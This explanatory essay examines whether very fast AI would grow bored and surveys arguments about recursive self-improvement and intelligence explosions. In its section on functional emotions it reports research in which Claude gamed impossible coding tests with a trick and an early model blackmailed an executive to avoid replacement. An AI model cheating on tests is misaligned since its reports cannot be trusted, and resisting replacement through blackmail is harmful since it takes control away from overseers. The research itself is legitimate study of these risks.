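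In *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?*, the blogger James Wallace Harris (2015) worries more about intelligence than speed. He thinks a machine two to ten times smarter than a person might still be curious enough to build better telescopes. At around 10 or 25 times, he thinks it would understand how the universe works and have nothing left to find out. It might then take up art, sit and contemplate, or shut itself off.

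This assumes there is a last thing to understand. Physics may have a final theory, but mathematics will always have open questions, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no workable list of axioms settles every question about whole numbers. A machine could still lose interest in the questions that remain. A commenter on Harris's post replied that an AI could reprogram itself not to be bored.

### A copy of a human brain

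Kuipers's guess is most plausible for a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Such a mind would have human needs because its makers would have copied them with the rest of the brain.

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University ran something like a slow version of Kuipers's weekend. They paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room, wearing goggles that let in light but no shapes and cardboard cuffs that kept them from feeling things with their hands. Many had planned to spend the time thinking about their studies. William Heron, one of the psychologists, reported in 1957 that nearly all the students found they could not think clearly about anything for long. Some hallucinated, and the psychologists had trouble keeping anyone for more than two or three days.

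An emulation running a million times faster than a person would experience three days in about a quarter of a second. If it reacted as the students did, it would be in trouble before the laboratory's staff had left for the weekend.

But the students could barely use their senses, while an emulation's makers could give it a simulated house, a library and company. People with a few comforts have sometimes done well in confinement. The mathematician André Weil spent part of 1940 in a French prison, where he could read books and write letters. His work went so well that he joked to his wife about arranging to be locked up for two or three months every year. His imprisonment was far shorter than 8,200 years, though, and nobody has any evidence about a human mind that old.

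Gwern calls the sealed room where a year passes in a day a "super-supermax prison", and argues that research there would suffer even if everyone stayed sane. Researchers constantly explain and defend their work to other people. Without that, they can easily spend a month on a mistake a colleague would have spotted, and a group shut in together may all make the same mistake. An emulation could avoid this by staying in touch with people outside. Gwern adds that if it ran out of things to do, it could slow itself to human speed.

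The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to wear out for a different reason. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulations that typically think a thousand times faster than people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says they can work usefully for about a subjective century before they have to retire to a slower speed. He explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that by then their minds would be too fragile to compete with younger workers. A subjective century takes a little over a month at a thousand times human speed, and it would take 53 minutes in Kuipers's laboratory.

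Hanson thinks this would happen even in a perfectly healthy brain, because he believes any complex system becomes less flexible as people adapt it to new uses. Programmers often find that each change to an old program makes the next one harder, until it is easier to start again. A mind that keeps learning might also become less flexible.

Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, replies that software tends to get better as people keep working on it. His main example is Linux, an operating system that began as a tool for one kind of personal computer. It has since become far more flexible and grown to more than 20 million lines of code by over 14,000 programmers. They divide the code into parts that they can change separately. If a phone has no sound, they can look at the few thousand lines that control the sound and ignore the other millions. Lemire thinks brains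 are divided similarly, since a stroke can take away someone's sight but leave their ability to walk.

Lemire also points out that if updates do the damage, as Hanson's view implies, programs that people change often should age faster than programs they leave alone. He believes the opposite happens. But his examples are all programs that survived. Nobody remembers most of the programs that became too tangled to fix, so Linux shows that software can avoid this problem but not how often it does. Hanson discusses the objection in *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In another post there, he warns that building artificial systems that don't rot may be much slower and more expensive than people expect.

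We can't settle the matter from human ageing. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity, fluid intelligence (quick and abstract thinking) peaks at around 20. If researchers also count abilities that come from experience, such as moral reasoning and knowing how to handle money, overall ability peaks at about 55 to 60. But nobody has observed an eighty-year-old's memories in a twenty-year-old's brain, so we can't tell how much of the later decline comes from a lifetime of learning and how much from failing cells, which an emulation wouldn't have.

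Experiments on artificial neural networks partly support Hanson. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn. When the networks had to tell two kinds of picture apart in a long series of tasks, accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to 77% by the two-thousandth, roughly the level of a far simpler network. The researchers remedied this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. So this kind of ageing seems to be real, but engineers may be able to treat it.

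### What is boredom for?

A mind not copied from a human would have no reason to be bored unless its designers built boredom in or it learned to be bored. Whether the designers would want it to feel boredom depends on what boredom does.

The psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues described boredom in 2012 as wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to. It can be surprisingly unpleasant. In experiments that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 2014, people sat alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had said earlier that they would pay to avoid the shock, yet 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button.

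Several psychologists think this unpleasantness has a purpose. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that people can attend to only a few things at once, and that they feel bored when the best other use of their attention becomes too valuable to pass up. Shane Bench and Heather Lench suggested in the same year that boredom motivates people to look for new goals when the old ones have stopped being rewarding. In both accounts, boredom is useful when there is something better to do. The McGill students had no such alternative, so their boredom continued without serving a purpose.

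An AI would need some capacity for boredom too, because without it the AI could spend a subjective century revising one paragraph. Unlike a person, though, it would not have to drop one idea to pursue another, since its owners could pay for more chips and run a second copy on the new idea.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has designed learning machines with a form of boredom since about 1990. One part of the machine predicts what it will observe next, and another part chooses what to do. An early version earned a reward whenever its predictions were wrong, to make it seek out what it didn't know. This has an obvious flaw: the machine could collect rewards for ever by watching something random, like the static on an untuned television. Schmidhuber's later designs reward improvement:

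reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning.

Suppose that the machine can spend an hour on any of the following, with the made-up error rates shown.

| What it observes | Error before | Error after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that it already understands | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A language that it has half learned | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

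The machine would choose to learn the language. As it approached fluency, the reward would shrink towards zero. Boredom here is just the lack of a reward, and it makes the machine switch to whatever it can learn the most from.

If someone shut such a machine in Kuipers's laboratory, it might eventually learn everything it could there. No choice would then bring any reward, so it would have no reason to prefer one to another. It would no longer be useful, but nothing in the design would make it suffer or lose its abilities. Reaching that point could take a very long time, since the machine could keep finding patterns in mathematics without new observations.

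Language models fall between these two cases. They aren't copied from a brain, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including much about bored and frustrated people. A model could therefore learn to write and act like a bored person, even though no one tried to build boredom into it.

### Models with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what six language models do without a task. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He gave each model a memory it could write to and a way to message a human operator, and told it, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Whenever a model finished a response, the software restarted it with that response as a note to itself. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

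Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, none of which was idleness. In seven runs the model chose a project and carried it out. One run of o3 began by recalling what it knew about how ants find their way. It then invented a search method in which simulated ants also leave a scent that means "keep away", worked out some of the maths, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs the model experimented on itself. Gemini, for instance, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and was wrong. In the other seven runs the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 were projects, and all three of Opus were philosophy.

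The setup encouraged some of this. Szeider's instructions also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and ended with "Enjoy!", so doing nothing would have gone against them. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training and not real self-awareness. The runs were also short, with a model writing on average between 45,000 and 83,000 characters of responses in ten cycles, which a person could read aloud in about an hour. We can't learn much from them about how a model would behave over a weekend, let alone 8,200 years.

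A small model did worse in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), which had Qwen3-4B set its own tasks over many runs, with instructions to be curious and a file for notes. The model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test whether a number is a perfect square. It also got stuck reading the same files repeatedly. Sometimes it failed to note that it had done a task, so it set itself the same one again. It did best when the researchers had it record the task, what it did and how that turned out. More boredom would have helped this model, because a bored person would have tried something else after the second perfect-square checker.

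The longest of these experiments put Kuipers's idea of company to the test. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or roles. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. To measure how far a conversation had moved, they converted the text of every ten rounds into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Such a list can be treated as a direction in space, and the distance between two passages is

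1 − cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between their directions. Passages with the same meaning have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 1.

On average, the last 500 rounds were at a cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten (an angle of about 36 degrees). The models kept using new words, but they were saying much the same things. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched to the models' conversations by topic and length, ranged more widely. That comparison is a little unfair, because people on Reddit come and go and bring news with them. The same three people talking for 1,000 rounds with no outside news might also start to repeat themselves.

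Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, and none reliably helped. These included mixing different models, adding more copies, changing the instructions, and inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds. Making word choice more random gave one model, Phi-4, a vocabulary 36 times larger, but the distance it moved from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training the models to be more varied made the separate conversations differ from each other, but only because each one broke down into its own repetitive nonsense. A single model talking to itself settled down in much the same way, so the presence of other models was not the cause.

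Staying near one subject isn't necessarily a failure, since a mathematician can make progress by spending a year on one theorem. But these models had no problem to solve and could have talked about anything.

The rut a conversation ends up in seems to depend on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When both sides were the same model, the debates started out alike and then drifted towards an ending typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the models had no side to argue. When two different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku's partners tended to pick up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

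Anthropic described the strangest example in 2025. Ko and Geiping recount that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to symbols. This may happen because each copy answers the other's enthusiasm with slightly more of its own. If every turn added 10%, thirty turns would multiply the enthusiasm by about 17. Kuipers might have recognised this as a kind of insanity, although the text seems more blissful than bored.

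New text can push a model out of a repetitive pattern. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted some new text partway through. About 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough to change how roughly half the runs ended. But 35% of the runs ended differently from an identical run even with no new text, so much of this was chance. Lasting changes depended on how much of the earlier text the model could see. When it could see only the last 12,000 characters, the new text soon dropped out of view, and at most 36% of the runs left their original pattern and were still outside it at the end. When it could see everything, 1,500 tokens of new text raised this to between 75% and 80%.

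### Desperation without boredom

None of these experiments looked for anything like distress inside the models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did so in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, though they studied models under pressure, not idle ones. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that way. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it read the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to "desperate", "calm" and so on. They could then look for the pattern in other situations, or add it to the model's activity to test its effect.

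Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes one test in which Claude faced programming tasks with impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any honest method could. The "desperate" pattern was weak on the first attempt and grew stronger with each failure. It peaked when Claude considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and it subsided once the trick had worked. Artificially adding the pattern made Claude cheat more often, and adding "calm" made it cheat less. In some cases, Claude's written reasoning looked composed and methodical as it cheated, despite the added desperation.

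In another test, an early version of the model played an assistant at a company that was about to replace it. The assistant had learned from company emails that the executive responsible was having an affair. This version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Extra desperation raised the rate and extra calm lowered it. Anthropic says the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

These patterns affect what the model does, so the researchers call them "functional emotions". They say this does not show that the model feels anything. The results are also about desperation, and we can't assume that a pattern for boredom would behave the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no signs of a mood that persists in the model's activity. The patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and can switch to a character's feelings when Claude is writing a story. The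 model can recover its earlier frustration from the text it has already written, but the researchers found nothing that would build up over thousands of years in the way Kuipers imagined.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether these patterns represent emotions. People in desperate stories are usually running out of options, so a pattern that represents "few options left" would show up in the same stories and might have the same effects. The method can't distinguish between the two. The distinction matters less to someone managing a fast AI, because repeated failure changed how the model worked on either reading, and a researcher that starts to fake its results under pressure is a problem whether or not it is unhappy.

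Developers can also influence these tendencies. Anthropic reports that training Sonnet 4.5 to be an assistant, after its initial training on text, made the "gloomy" and "reflective" patterns more active and the "exasperated" one less so. A fast mind among slow people would presumably be most prone to exasperation.

### Pause it, slow it down or start again

Kuipers's staff could have prevented the problem by switching off the computers before they went to celebrate. A program that isn't running has no subjective time. If it saves its state when it starts a week-long experiment and resumes when the result arrives, no time passes for it during that week, instead of 19 years. AI systems built on language models largely work this way already, because the model does no computing until someone sends it more text. Szeider had to write special software to keep his models running when they had no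 task.

If the AI has to monitor something over a weekend, its owners can slow it to ordinary human speed, so the weekend lasts no longer for it than for a person. They lose the advantage of speed for those hours, but speed is worth little when the AI has nothing to work on.

They can also restart the AI from a saved copy. In the economy Hanson imagines, most emulations are "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. A laboratory could replace one mind that works for 8,200 years with about 430,000 shifts of one subjective week, each starting fresh with a note from the last. Spending an hour reading the note would use only 2.5% of a forty-hour week. The greater loss is whatever the note leaves out. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, and it is hard to imagine him proving it if he had to hand the work to a stranger every week. If an emulation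 can feel, ending a copy might also be a serious wrong.

A single breakdown would not hold back progress for long either. An AI that went mad after three subjective days would do so within a quarter of a second, and the staff would find out and try something different. They could test thousands of changes in an afternoon. Boredom would prevent runaway progress only if every version they tried failed, including the ones they paused, slowed down or restarted.

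Restarting a model helps less with the repetitiveness that Kong and colleagues found. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of their debates, each model drifted back to much the same place, so a fresh copy with nothing to do would probably become repetitive in the same way as the old one. Giving the model a task may work better. To reduce the repetition, Kong and colleagues changed the models, their settings and their instructions, but did not give them problems with answers that a program could check. In October 2026, OpenAI's model worked on such problems for about three hours each and made progress on 372 of them.

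## Why might self-improvement follow quickly from near-human ability?

A fast AI that never grew bored would still have to turn its thinking into better AI. The oldest argument that it could relies on machine design being intellectual work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. His argument has three steps.

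1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He expected a computer's pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but thought the machine would probably also need to do an enormous number of things at once.

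The third step doesn't quite lead to an explosion, because a machine that is better than people at designing machines might still be unable to design one better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) resolves this by considering a machine that people designed, which must be one of the machines people can design. If it can design something better than all of those, it can design something better than itself. The same argument applies to its successor, and so on.

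But thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system, and they build on decades of other people's work. A machine that narrowly beat the cleverest researcher might still design worse AI than a whole company does. Good avoided this problem by starting with a machine far more intelligent than any person, but near-human AI would not be that intelligent.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks Good set the starting point for self-improvement much too high. Natural selection can't write a computer science paper, yet it produced human intelligence by trial and error. By one estimate, this took between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> organisms, so the example shows that a designer can do without cleverness only if it can run a very large search.

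### Extending the method that worked

Chalmers, a philosopher, offers an argument that does start at human level:

1. Whoever builds human-level AI will use a method that they can easily improve, or one that soon leads to such a method.
2. They will soon improve it.
3. The improved method will produce AI more intelligent than any person.

Some methods fail the first condition. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still ordinary. Programs and learning algorithms are different, because people nearly always find ways to improve them. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess.

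Language models fit the argument well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it go three times as far. Together these multiply the effective computing by

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11,

which they round down to ten. Nothing in this recipe has to change when a model reaches human level. It could carry AI past the best people even if the AI did no research at all, although the spending can't grow like this for long. Ten years at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by almost 10,000.

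Walsh quotes Chalmers's claim about learning algorithms and questions whether we should expect to improve them soon. Progress has been slow and difficult, and the algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that no amount of tuning can raise. Walsh's larger objection is that the argument conflates being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Deep learning made computers far better at recognising speech, but that ability did nothing to improve deep learning, which researchers had to do themselves. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners.

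This objection is a good reason not to expect a speech recogniser to improve itself. It is weaker against near-human AI, which by definition can do AI research, including improving learning algorithms. By late 2026, AI was already doing some of this work. Walsh's distinction is still useful for judging which skills matter. A model that writes flawless code but can't tell a promising idea from a dull one lacks some of what it needs to build a better model.

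Chalmers similarly restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument then needs only an ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities will improve too if they are correlated with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

### Does a smarter designer make a proportionately smarter machine?

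One round of improvement would not take AI far beyond people. To argue that improvement would continue, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. The thesis therefore has to hold for only about fifty rounds.

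As evidence, Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between their abilities was fairly small, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is little evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

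Thorstad is right that one example can't support a thesis about fifty generations. Chalmers himself says diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He argues that even if returns do diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

He adds a gain in intelligence to the speed explosion. Each AI takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The tenth successor arrives after slightly less than four calendar years and is 1,024 times as fast as the original but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The process is quick because speed keeps doubling; without that, the same ten rounds would take twenty years.

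### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* puts the argument as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort going into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to improve the AI by one unit. Progress speeds up if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance.

Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving an AI to jump at around human level, for two reasons. People will put more money and talent into a project that is clearly close to success, and the AI will start to do a large share of the work itself. The AI's share can rise suddenly, for example, if a laboratory keeps 1,000 human researchers throughout while the AI's contribution grows tenfold each year.

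| Year | AI's work, in human researchers | Total effort | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,010 | |
| 1 | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 450% |

The AI improves at a steady rate throughout, but for the first year hardly anyone would notice a difference in the laboratory's progress. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. In the table, it comes in the third year.

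This is also the best answer to another of Walsh's objections, that there is no reason for runaway growth to begin at human-level intelligence. Walsh argues that human intelligence is one stretch of a scale that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us, and that science has repeatedly found people to be less special than they thought. Walsh also asks whether "human level" means the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Some advocates answer that only people can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this is circular, because it assumes that people can design a machine clever enough to start the process.

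Human level matters in the table because people currently do the research, not because human minds are special. AI matches people at some parts of the job years before others, so the crossover could be less sudden than the table shows.

The rate of progress depends on effort divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard improvements are to find. If improvements became eleven times harder to find, the laboratory with 11,000 researchers' worth of effort would progress no faster than a laboratory with 1,000 had before. Bostrom therefore also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is a copy of a brain, its makers could soon simplify it to run faster, or copy the brains of other people with different skills. Or one key insight might be missing until everything else is in place, so that finding it improves the AI enormously at once.

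Thorstad accepts that improvements like those to a copied brain are plausible, but not that they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom himself says that work on copied brains might soon reach diminishing returns. The missing-insight scenario is also possible, but we could say the same of any unfinished technology, and large projects rarely turn out that way.

Bostrom's conclusions also go far beyond faster progress. In one of his models, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. This result depends on assumptions about recalcitrance, not on the ratio alone, and nobody had measured recalcitrance for human-level AI when Bostrom wrote.

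### Copying, sharing and working without rest

Some advantages of a machine researcher require no new ideas. Developers can copy a trained AI, so a laboratory with one AI researcher can have a second as soon as it has the chips to run it, whereas every human researcher needs about twenty years of education.

Genewein and colleagues calculate that if present trends lasted ten years, effective computing would grow by a factor of ten billion. For each copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could run then, more than the number of people alive. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, the computing cost of a given piece of AI work would fall by about three quarters each year. A day of machine research that cost a million dollars, too much to replace a human researcher, would cost less than a thousand dollars five years later. They add that more advanced AI may need much more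 computing, which would offset some of the gain.

An AI also doesn't need sleep, so it can work all 168 hours of the week and do 4.2 times as much as an equally fast person who works forty. Yudkowsky counts this as only a small factor, and it is small compared with the gain that might come from copying the AI.

Sharing knowledge between copies of a model could matter more. During training, developers run many copies on different data and combine what they have learned after each step, so every copy benefits from what any one has seen. Merging copies that have learned separately for a long time is harder because their internal changes may be incompatible, though they can still exchange notes, as people do.

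Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to show how much people lose by being able to share skill only through words. Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars advised them. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky thinks the team would have done much better if its members could have copied chess skill from the best of them to the rest. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the comparison less fair.

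The main reason to doubt that a million copies would transform AI research is that adding scientists doesn't seem to have transformed human science, and Yudkowsky agrees that it hasn't. There were vastly more scientists from 1970 to 2010 than in the forty years before, yet he judges that the world changed no more. Whether the same would be true of AI depends on the cause. If each discovery has to wait for the one before, or if problems keep getting harder, AIs doing research would have the same difficulty.

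If human failings slow research, machines might avoid them. A field may not accept a new idea until an older generation retires, and funders may back the wrong projects. Yudkowsky also tentatively suggests that any organisation has room for only a few "heroes", and that everyone else senses this and stops trying to do anything remarkable. That would explain why a start-up of ten people can be as inventive as a corporation of ten thousand.

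He mostly blames people, though he says this sort of sociology isn't his field. He relies mainly on impressions, and groups of AIs may have failings of their own. When Kong and colleagues left models to talk among themselves, the conversations kept returning to the same few themes, and adding more copies didn't help.

### How long does each round take?

Yudkowsky calls the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by using each improvement to make the next. He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled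 every two minutes.

When *k* is 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,150 generations to double. This took two minutes only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If *k* had been 1.0006 even without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. So *k* determines whether the reaction grows, but its growth rate also depends on the time between generations.

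How long an AI takes to make each improvement depends on the kind of improvement. A new chip factory takes years, while a change to a program may take an hour. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the owner can keep reinvesting, the hourly one grows more than 6,000-fold in the year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its own software and rent existing computers, and to build chip factories only after it runs out of quicker options. But a large language model takes weeks or months to train. An AI that has to train a successor for each improvement would take far longer than an hour per round, though it might find gains that need no training, such as better tools.

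Yudkowsky argues mainly from human evolution that the returns are large. About 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas a mind that improved itself would get better at making improvements, so it should make the same gains at an accelerating pace.

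We can't conclude much from these dates without also knowing how much brains improved in each period. Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is greatly simplified, and adds that brain sizes and tools also suggest steady or quickening progress. He also accepts that what is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa.

Another objection is that people owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which lets them build on each other's discoveries. A species can acquire language only once, so AI could not repeat that gain. Yudkowsky grants that there may have been one-time gains like this, but finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already made all of them. A program might, for example, be able to expand and rewrite itself, which people can't do with their brains.

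He also predicted that almost any self-improving system would either get stuck or take off, with only a narrow range in which it would make slow, steady progress. AI has contributed more and more to its own development for several years without clearly doing either. The range is therefore wider than he suggested, though this doesn't refute him, since he expected systems within it to be moving towards takeoff.

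### What speed adds

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved away from the speed explosion he had described in 1996. He no longer expected faster hardware to play a large part, because he thought better algorithms would matter more.

Having more thinkers can't fully replace thinking faster, because many discoveries have to come in order. A long series of them separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh, and nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Yudkowsky estimates that a human conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day, although each step would be much simpler than a remark.

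Yudkowsky suggests judging how much faster thinkers would help by whether laboratories close at night. If a laboratory closes so that its staff can sleep, their thinking must limit its progress more than its equipment does. Telescopes and particle accelerators are exceptions, because they run on tight schedules and don't sit idle overnight. Since most laboratories do close, he concludes that thinking is the bottleneck in most fields.

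By the same test, AI research looks more like astronomy. Companies keep their most expensive chips busy day and night, and researchers compete for time on them. This suggests that speed alone would help less in AI research, the field most important for self-improvement, than in an ordinary laboratory. Faster thinking would still help, because better-chosen experiments would get more out of every hour on the chips.

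Yudkowsky replies to this kind of problem by arguing that investment goes wherever the bottleneck is. Human scientists' brains can't be sped up, so there has been little reason to build very fast instruments for them. If the scientists were fast and the instruments slow, nearly all the money would go into instruments. He concedes that faster instruments would take time to build and could delay a takeoff, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

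### Ceilings

IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) describes the prediction as a series of machine generations arriving weeks or days apart rather than decades or years. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later studied the brain, disagreed in the magazine's special report that June. He said a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but because there are limits to how large and fast a computer can be, we would only reach the same place a little sooner.

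Hawkins is surely right that intelligence has a ceiling, but we don't know how high it is or how quickly machines might approach it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution, having only just produced human intelligence, had happened to stop near the limit. Chess suggests some room for improvement on human ability. Yudkowsky notes that a program running on 2.8 billion operations a second plays far better than Kasparov, while common estimates of the brain's capacity are hundreds of thousands of times higher. But chess is an unusually favourable case, since nothing in our evolution prepared us for it.

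Thorstad thinks growth would slow well before any final limit. One slow component can limit the speed of a whole system, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Growth that looks unstoppable often slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would have become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion and growing more slowly.

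The argument still allows for substantial growth. In the same example, the population more than doubled before its growth began to slow in the late 1960s, and it has more than doubled again since. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but agrees that diminishing returns are less of a threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would still take twenty years.

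Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits increased 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains.

Whether self-improvement looks fast depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line means odds that rise exponentially. Walsh makes the same point in reverse, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But changing the scale doesn't help in every case. For example, extending a weather forecast by one day adds only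 one day's worth of value, however much computing it takes.

### One leader or many?

Hanson expects the gains from self-improvement to spread across the economy, whereas many descriptions of rapid self-improvement involve a single AI that leaves all others behind. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thinks that no one AI could contribute more than a tiny part of the world's progress in computing, just as no one person or company does now. Growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more work. It could still become very fast, and Hanson has predicted a world economy that takes between a month and a year to double.

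The disagreement is partly about how easily improvements spread from one system to another. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could import knowledge that richer countries already had. Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with our ancestors this way because the genes behind human brains didn't spread to them. Laggards will catch up if AI improvements spread like ideas in an economy, but the leader may pull away if they only work inside the system that made them.

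Yudkowsky leans towards expecting a single leader, mainly because he thinks the returns will be so large that even a week's head start could become decisive. He admits that Hanson has a point about sharing, and that open-source chess programs improved faster because their makers could borrow from each other. Events in October 2026 look more like what Hanson describes, at least among the largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month, so neither was far ahead on that problem. But Yudkowsky points out that nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so people could fall behind even if advances spread among companies and no single AI took the lead.

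### What AI researchers expect

Genewein and colleagues (June 2026) treat recursive improvement as one of four ways AI could advance past human level, along with making existing systems larger, finding a new approach to AI, and having large groups of AIs work together. All four could happen at once. They think AI that speeds up AI research could in principle make growth faster than exponential, but they agree with Thorstad that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. Obstacles usually slow such growth, producing an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows at what point the slowdown would start for AI research.

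Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

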